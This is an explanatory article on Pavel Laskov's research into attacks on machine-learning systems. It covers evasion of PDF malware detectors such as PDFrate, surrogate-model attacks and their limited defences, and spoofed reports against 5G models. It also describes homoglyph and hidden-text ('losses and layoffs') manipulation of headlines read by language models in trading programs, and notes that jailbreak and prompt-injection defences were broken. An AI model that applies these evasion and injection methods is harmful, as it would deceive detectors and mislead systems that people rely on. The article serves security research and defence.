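All this assumes that the attacker knows the trained model. In a second set of experiments, the attacker knew only the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate model on 100 other files labelled by the real detector. Attacks designed against the surrogate worked nearly as well on the real detector. The surrogate's training files came from the same small collection as the rest of the data, which made it easier to imitate the target. The attack changed keyword counts without producing working PDFs, a step Biggio and colleagues thought would be straightforward.

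### Attacking a detector in public use

Šrndić and Laskov next attacked PDFrate, an online system built by Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou of George Mason University. Anyone can upload a PDF and get a score. PDFrate is a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and the score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov distinguished three things an attacker may know about a detector: its features, its training data and its learning algorithm. An attacker may know each well or poorly, which gives eight combinations. They tested the four in which the attacker knows the features well, because they knew of no way to attack a detector without that knowledge. Even then, they had only partial knowledge of the features of PDFrate, the detector they attacked. Its developers had described 135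 of its 202 features, and Šrndić and Laskov could influence 68.

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have been especially hard to disguise. Before any changes, PDFrate gave all but three of them a maliciousness score of 100 per cent. The researchers altered the files in ways that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate does not, and used a separate detection service to confirm that the files were still malicious. One attack copied the feature values of harmless files. The other used the gradient method from 2013. Since PDFrate is a random forest, which has no usable gradient, they ran this method on a surrogate SVM and sent PDFrate only the finished files.

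An attacker who knew only the features brought the median score down to about 33 per cent. Knowing the training data and the algorithm as well lowered it only a little further, to about 28 per cent. PDFrate has no official threshold, but at a threshold of 50 per cent, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every attack except the weakest. The attack worked even when its surrogate, an SVM trained without PDFrate's data, classified only 61 per cent of that data correctly.

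PDFrate is a nonlinear classifier, so this result counted against the guess that such classifiers resist evasion. It was also an easy target in some respects, because its features were well documented, it did not retrain, and it gave attackers an exact score, which revealed more than a plain yes or no would have.

### Defences that fit only one attack

Smutz and Stavrou had foreseen evasion and proposed adding examples of the expected attack to the training data as a defence. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this works against exactly that attack. When they used their own attack on a model prepared for a different one, the model's accuracy fell below 10 per cent. Training on examples of their attack restored its accuracy, but a defender would have to know in advance which attack to expect.

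They concluded that the only way to protect detectors with hand-picked features was to keep enough of those features secret. This is hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs's principle, on which Laskov had based his analysis of poisoning. Secrecy also turned out to offer little protection. In his thesis, Šrndić cites a later attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The attackers started with no knowledge of the filter, recovered 85 per cent of its 2,130 scoring rules, and got 100 phishing pages past it by changing fewer than four features per page on average.

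Smutz and Stavrou answered with a different defence, which labels a file uncertain when the trees disagree, meaning that between 25 and 75 per cent of them vote "malicious". Against the 2014 attacks, this cut the success rate to between 7 and 10 per cent, or 33 per cent for an attacker who knew the features, the training data and the algorithm. Only about 1.6 per cent of harmless files were labelled uncertain. Someone has to examine every uncertain file, and Šrndić expected their share to grow in practice, as new software produces PDFs unlike those in the training data.

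Xu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, showed that an attacker can fool a detector without a list of its features or a surrogate. Their program makes random changes to a malicious file, keeps the variants that the detector scores as less malicious, and repeats the process. It runs each variant on an isolated computer to check that the file still does harm. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that attackers can only add content, but this program also deletes and replaces it. The attack requires the detector's score for every variant and a rough idea of what kind of features matter. It succeeded with all 500 files they tried, both against a copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had released and against a detector that Xu and colleagues call Hidost.

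Šrndić replied that the second detector was the one from 2013, and that nobody had yet tested the security of Hidost. He found the result plausible but probably too optimistic. The 500 files exploited only two flaws in one version of Adobe's reader. More seriously, before any attack the detector had recognised just 502 of 1,384 candidate files, although it had caught more than 99 per cent in its own laboratory tests. Šrndić suspected that Xu and colleagues had fed it features in the wrong format. PDFrate recognised 1,378 of the same 1,384 files, so this objection does not affect the result against PDFrate.

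### Who was first?

Attacks on already trained models predate the 2013 paper that Laskov, Biggio and Nelson co-wrote, although the University of Liechtenstein says the three conceived the first one that year. The paper cites earlier work on evasion, including studies of spam filters by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek in 2005, as well as a 2012 article that Nelson co-wrote. Biggio and Roli also trace the field back to 2004. The early attacks on spam filters misspelled words typical of spam or added words typical of honest mail, starting with those the filter weighted most heavily.

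Biggio and colleagues explain that the earlier methods worked only on linear classifiers and on those where the region of one class is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. Their method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks and SVMs with most common kernels. The paper also introduced the resemblance term. Biggio and Roli, assessing their own work, add that the paper was the first to show attacks carrying over from a surrogate to the real model. They also say that it contains the first adversarial examples for handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers. The paper does not support this second claim, because its digit experiment, which altered a 3 so that it was classified as a 7, used a linear SVM.

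The 2013 attack became better known through a parallel discovery. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, from Google, New York University and the University of Montreal, independently found that tiny changes to a picture can make a deep neural network misidentify what it shows. They named such inputs adversarial examples. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what networks learn, not to study security, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the difference was almost imperceptible.

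Both groups used gradients, but Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer, while Biggio and colleagues limited the change and searched within that limit for the lowest detector score. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, whereas security depends on the worst an attacker can do within realistic limits. A malware writer, for example, needs an altered PDF to still work but does not need it to look the same to a human.

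Researchers encountered the problem of flat gradients again when they later tried to protect deep networks. Distillation, a well-known defence, made the gradients hard for attackers to use, but attacks designed on a surrogate model still evaded it.

Defences for today's language models have shown a similar weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in text the model reads. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero.

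## What has Laskov worked on since 2014, and what does he say about the risks of AI?

Laskov published little while he worked at Huawei's European Research Center in Munich. An online bibliography lists only one paper from 2015 to 2020, on the Hidost detector. The University of Liechtenstein says he led a team for "Big Data Threat Analysis", whereas Liechtenstein Business, in *Data security specialist to hold inaugural lecture*, calls him head of a "Security Product Innovation Team". If the team developed products, that may explain why he published so little.

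Laskov's inaugural lecture as holder of the Hilti Chair was about hidden cryptocurrency mining. Criminals hijack other people's computers to do the calculations that earn new coins, and the owners pay for the electricity and the wear. Software on each computer can detect this fairly easily, but installing and maintaining it everywhere is expensive. Laskov's group developed a method that monitors an organisation's internet gateway instead. According to the University of Liechtenstein's *Security* page, it works even when the traffic is encrypted. It relies on metadata, which is information about a connection rather than its content. The detectors that Laskov and Rieck built earlier in Berlin compared the bytes inside each connection, which encryption scrambles.

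According to the University of Liechtenstein's *Data and Application Security* page, the chair still works on detecting malware, phishing and unusual network traffic. It also studies how attackers deceive AI models and how systems that depend on those models fail under attack. Laskov has supervised doctoral projects on AI in 5G mobile networks since 2021 and on AI in finance since 2024. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the same attacks on AI models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist manipulation, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples.

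Laskov wrote most of the papers on these subjects with Giovanni Apruzzese, a colleague in Liechtenstein who has also become a prominent critic of how researchers study attacks on machine learning.

### Attacks from an ordinary phone

Researchers have proposed using machine learning for many decisions in a 5G network, such as which connections get priority and how much power an antenna devotes to each phone. Earlier studies of attacks on such models assumed that the attacker could inspect the model or at least see its outputs, which would usually require breaking into the operator's network. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022), which Laskov co-wrote, examined what an attacker could do with only a phone and a valid subscription.

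They called this attacker "myopic". The attacker knows some of the features the model uses and can influence some of those by changing how the phone behaves, but never sees the model, its training data or its predictions. The attacker therefore has no gradient to follow and no labels for training a surrogate model, and can only guess.

In one of six case studies, a neural network divided the transmission power of four base stations among 20 phones, using the positions the phones reported. The attacker stayed in place but reported a position farther from the base station, expecting to receive more power. The attacker's spectral efficiency, the data rate for a given amount of radio spectrum, rose by about 3 per cent, while that of other phones in the same cell fell by 3 to 20 per cent. The model allocated power sensibly for the positions it received, so a more accurate model would not have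 prevented the attack.

Another model predicted the quality of a phone's connection from its last 30 reports, sent once a second. The attacker falsified only one report a minute, but each stayed among the last 30 for half a minute, so about half of the predictions used false data. Reporting a quality of zero did much more harm than shifting the true value by up to three points.

Guessing did not always work. In a test with recorded internet traffic, the attacker controlled six devices, about 5 per cent of the network, and padded their traffic to confuse a model that sorted connections by importance. The padding barely affected three of the devices but strongly affected the other three. When the model also learned from the padded traffic, its performance on the whole network fell only after the attacker had altered at least half of the six devices' records.

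Two defences worked well in another case study, in which the attacker made a phone report a false signal strength. Training the model on examples of this attack protected it, as did removing the feature that the attacker could change, and each reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent. Both defences require the defender to anticipate the attack correctly, and the defence that Smutz and Stavrou had proposed for PDFrate had the same weakness.

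No 5G equipment that uses machine learning was available for such research, so Apruzzese and colleagues rebuilt the models from public data, some of it simulated. They found myopic attacks less effective than attacks by someone who knows the model, but argued that myopic attacks take far fewer resources to launch. Several telecommunications companies they interviewed acknowledged the risk.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

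Laskov's bibliography includes the report of a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, which brought researchers and practitioners to Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess", and the discussion led to a paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Laskov was not one of its six authors, but its criticism applies to much of the field he helped to found, including the gradient attacks of 2012 and 2013.

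Apruzzese and Anderson's team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a sample of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

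The company's sample would have missed a good gradient attack. The company supplied pages that its detector classified with low confidence, but such an attack pushes an input well past the decision boundary, so the detector classifies it as harmless with high confidence. Incident databases may also omit successful evasions, because the victims do not notice them. The researchers said of their claim that real attackers do not compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

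Their argument about the effort and expense of attacks does not depend on that claim. Researchers usually measure effort by counting queries, which are the inputs an attacker sends to the detector to see how it responds. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and a count of queries does not include the time they spent thinking. Only three of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in money.

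An attacker also has to defeat a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Facebook's spam defence, for example, has several layers that combine learned models with other techniques. The first layers block attackers who send large numbers of queries, and deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. Apruzzese and Anderson's team therefore urged researchers to describe the entire system, estimate what an attack costs, and value defences even if they stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

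Laskov's experience with PDF files supports part of this. In the ten-week trial of his 2013 detector, the worst evasion came from files whose makers probably didn't know the detector existed.

Defences also suffer from unrealistic testing. In *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023) observed that security practitioners distrust intrusion detectors that use machine learning because researchers mostly try to beat one another's results and neglect practical matters such as hardware. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review.) The three researchers retested existing methods in hundreds of configurations, under various attacks and on four hardware platforms, and surveyed practitioners to check their conclusions.

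### A false price and a false headline

*The Ephemeral Threat* (2025), by Advije Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, is about attacks on programs that trade shares automatically. Apruzzese and Rizvani describe the experiment in the project poster *SAMLAF*. A neural network forecast the next day's prices of 38 stocks, and a trading program that used the forecasts earned 25 per cent in a two-year simulation. The attacker could not see inside the program, but could slightly alter the price of one stock on one day, so that the change looked like a transmission error. The researchers tried this on each of 666 days. More than 60 per cent of the alterations reduced the final return, and the rest had no effect or increased it.

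Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, turned from prices to headlines. Their program traded ten large American stocks and gave each one a daily score:

score = w₁ × (forecast price change) + w₂ × (average news sentiment over seven days).

The two weights add up to 1. A language model identifies the company in a headline, then rates the news from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The program buys the stock if its score is above a threshold, bets on a fall if the score is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. It gained 19.2 per cent in a 14-month simulation, compared with 7.9 per cent for a version without news.

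The attacker can change the headlines about one company on one day, but only in ways a human reader won't notice. One method replaces letters in the company's name with homoglyphs, characters from another alphabet that look the same, such as the Cyrillic "А". The model fails to recognise the company, so the program ignores the news. The other method adds the words "losses and layoffs" in code that stops a web browser from displaying them, but the model still processes them.

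The effect lasts longer than a day. On 1 August 2024, the program received nine headlines from searches for Nvidia, with an average sentiment of 0.50. The hidden words lowered that average to −0.89. This lowered the seven-day average by only about 0.20, but the false value stayed in it for a week. One wrong trade also changes how much money is available for later trades.

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the attack for every stock and every day with news. With FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, homoglyphs reduced the 14-month return by an average of 3.7 percentage points and hidden text by 3.2. Individual results varied widely. Altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return by 17.7 points, nearly the whole profit, while using homoglyphs in Nvidia's headlines a day later raised it by 4.6.

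Other models resisted homoglyphs better:

| Model | Return without attack | Companies recognised, before and after | Average change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% → 0.9% | 4.5 points |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% → 11.2% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% → 50.0% | 2.0 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% → 88.4% | 0.5 points |

The last column counts both gains and losses as changes, so FinBERT's figure is higher than its average loss of 3.7 points. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, often detected the foreign letters and corrected them.

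o3 resisted the attack better but earned 2.7 points less than FinLLaMA when nobody attacked. Even if every change in the table were a loss, switching from FinLLaMA to o3 would earn more on average only if the chance of such an attack within the 14 months were above roughly 80 per cent. A simple filter is a cheaper defence. Rizvani and colleagues wrote one that turns the Cyrillic letters back into Latin ones, and it stopped every homoglyph attack they tried. But an attacker can use other substitutes, such as the vertical bar in "Goog|e", and a filter that replaced every vertical bar would damage genuine headlines.

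These papers partly answer the objection from practice. Their attackers need no gradients and no access to the model, and the researchers measure the damage in money. Rizvani and colleagues also found that three common tools for extracting text from web pages pass on hidden words, and that three trading platforms did not clean the text they took in. The researchers informed the platforms in September 2025. Of 27 finance professionals who answered their survey, 24 considered it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system into a wrong trade. But that question covered ordinary false reports as well as invisible edits.

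The calculation still leaves out what the attacker would gain and what the attack would require. Lowering a stranger's trading profit does not by itself earn the attacker anything, and changing a headline at its source takes a dishonest editor or a break-in. Someone with that access might do better to publish a false story and trade on the reaction. Rizvani and colleagues mention the hacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account, which caused losses of billions of dollars without any invisible text.

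A later study, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), tested openly false stories on trading agents run by language models. Over 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks, the attacks succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average. The stories worked because they had the same marks of credibility as real news, so a filter that looks only at the text cannot tell them apart. The study recommends checking a story's source and limiting large trades.

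### Laskov's views on risk

Few public statements by Laskov alone are on record apart from his 2008 call for papers. The newspaper Liechtensteiner Vaterland reported that he spoke at a public science event in Liechtenstein about cybercriminals' use of AI.

He returned to criminal uses of AI in *SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI* (Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2024), a review he wrote with 15 co-authors. They analysed 95 research papers and 38 talks from security conferences, surveyed 549 people and consulted 12 experts. They concluded that attackers can already use AI in worrying ways, some of which earlier research had overlooked. Laskov supervised a doctoral project on the same subject from 2021 to 2025. According to the University of Liechtenstein's *Hackers and AI* page, AI lets attackers launch more targeted and complex attacks, more often and on a larger scale. The project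 also set out to study the limits of such attacks.

His co-written papers on the security of AI systems themselves have been consistent for more than a decade. In 2010, Kloft and Laskov called the understanding of the subject "rather patchy" and rejected the idea that it had a single answer. *Wild Networks* noted in 2022 that nobody had found a universal defence against adversarial examples, and that any defence may make a model perform worse when it is not under attack. In 2026, Rizvani and colleagues again considered universal defences hard to achieve and recommended combining several partial ones.

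His methods have changed more than this view. In 2010, Kloft and Laskov held that experiments cannot establish security, and they proved limits on what an attacker can gain. The later papers rely on experiments and simulations, which can show that a system is vulnerable, because one successful attack is enough, but not that it is safe. By the 2010 standard, o3's good results show only that it withstood two particular tricks.

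Kloft and Laskov were nevertheless optimistic that learning systems can be protected if something outside the learning algorithm limits the attacker. In 2026, Rizvani and colleagues also recommended measures outside the model. They want news vendors to record the source of every headline, explain how they clean the text, and keep both the raw code and the version readers see.

All of these statements are about people who attack AI systems or use AI to attack others, and Laskov takes no position in them on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.
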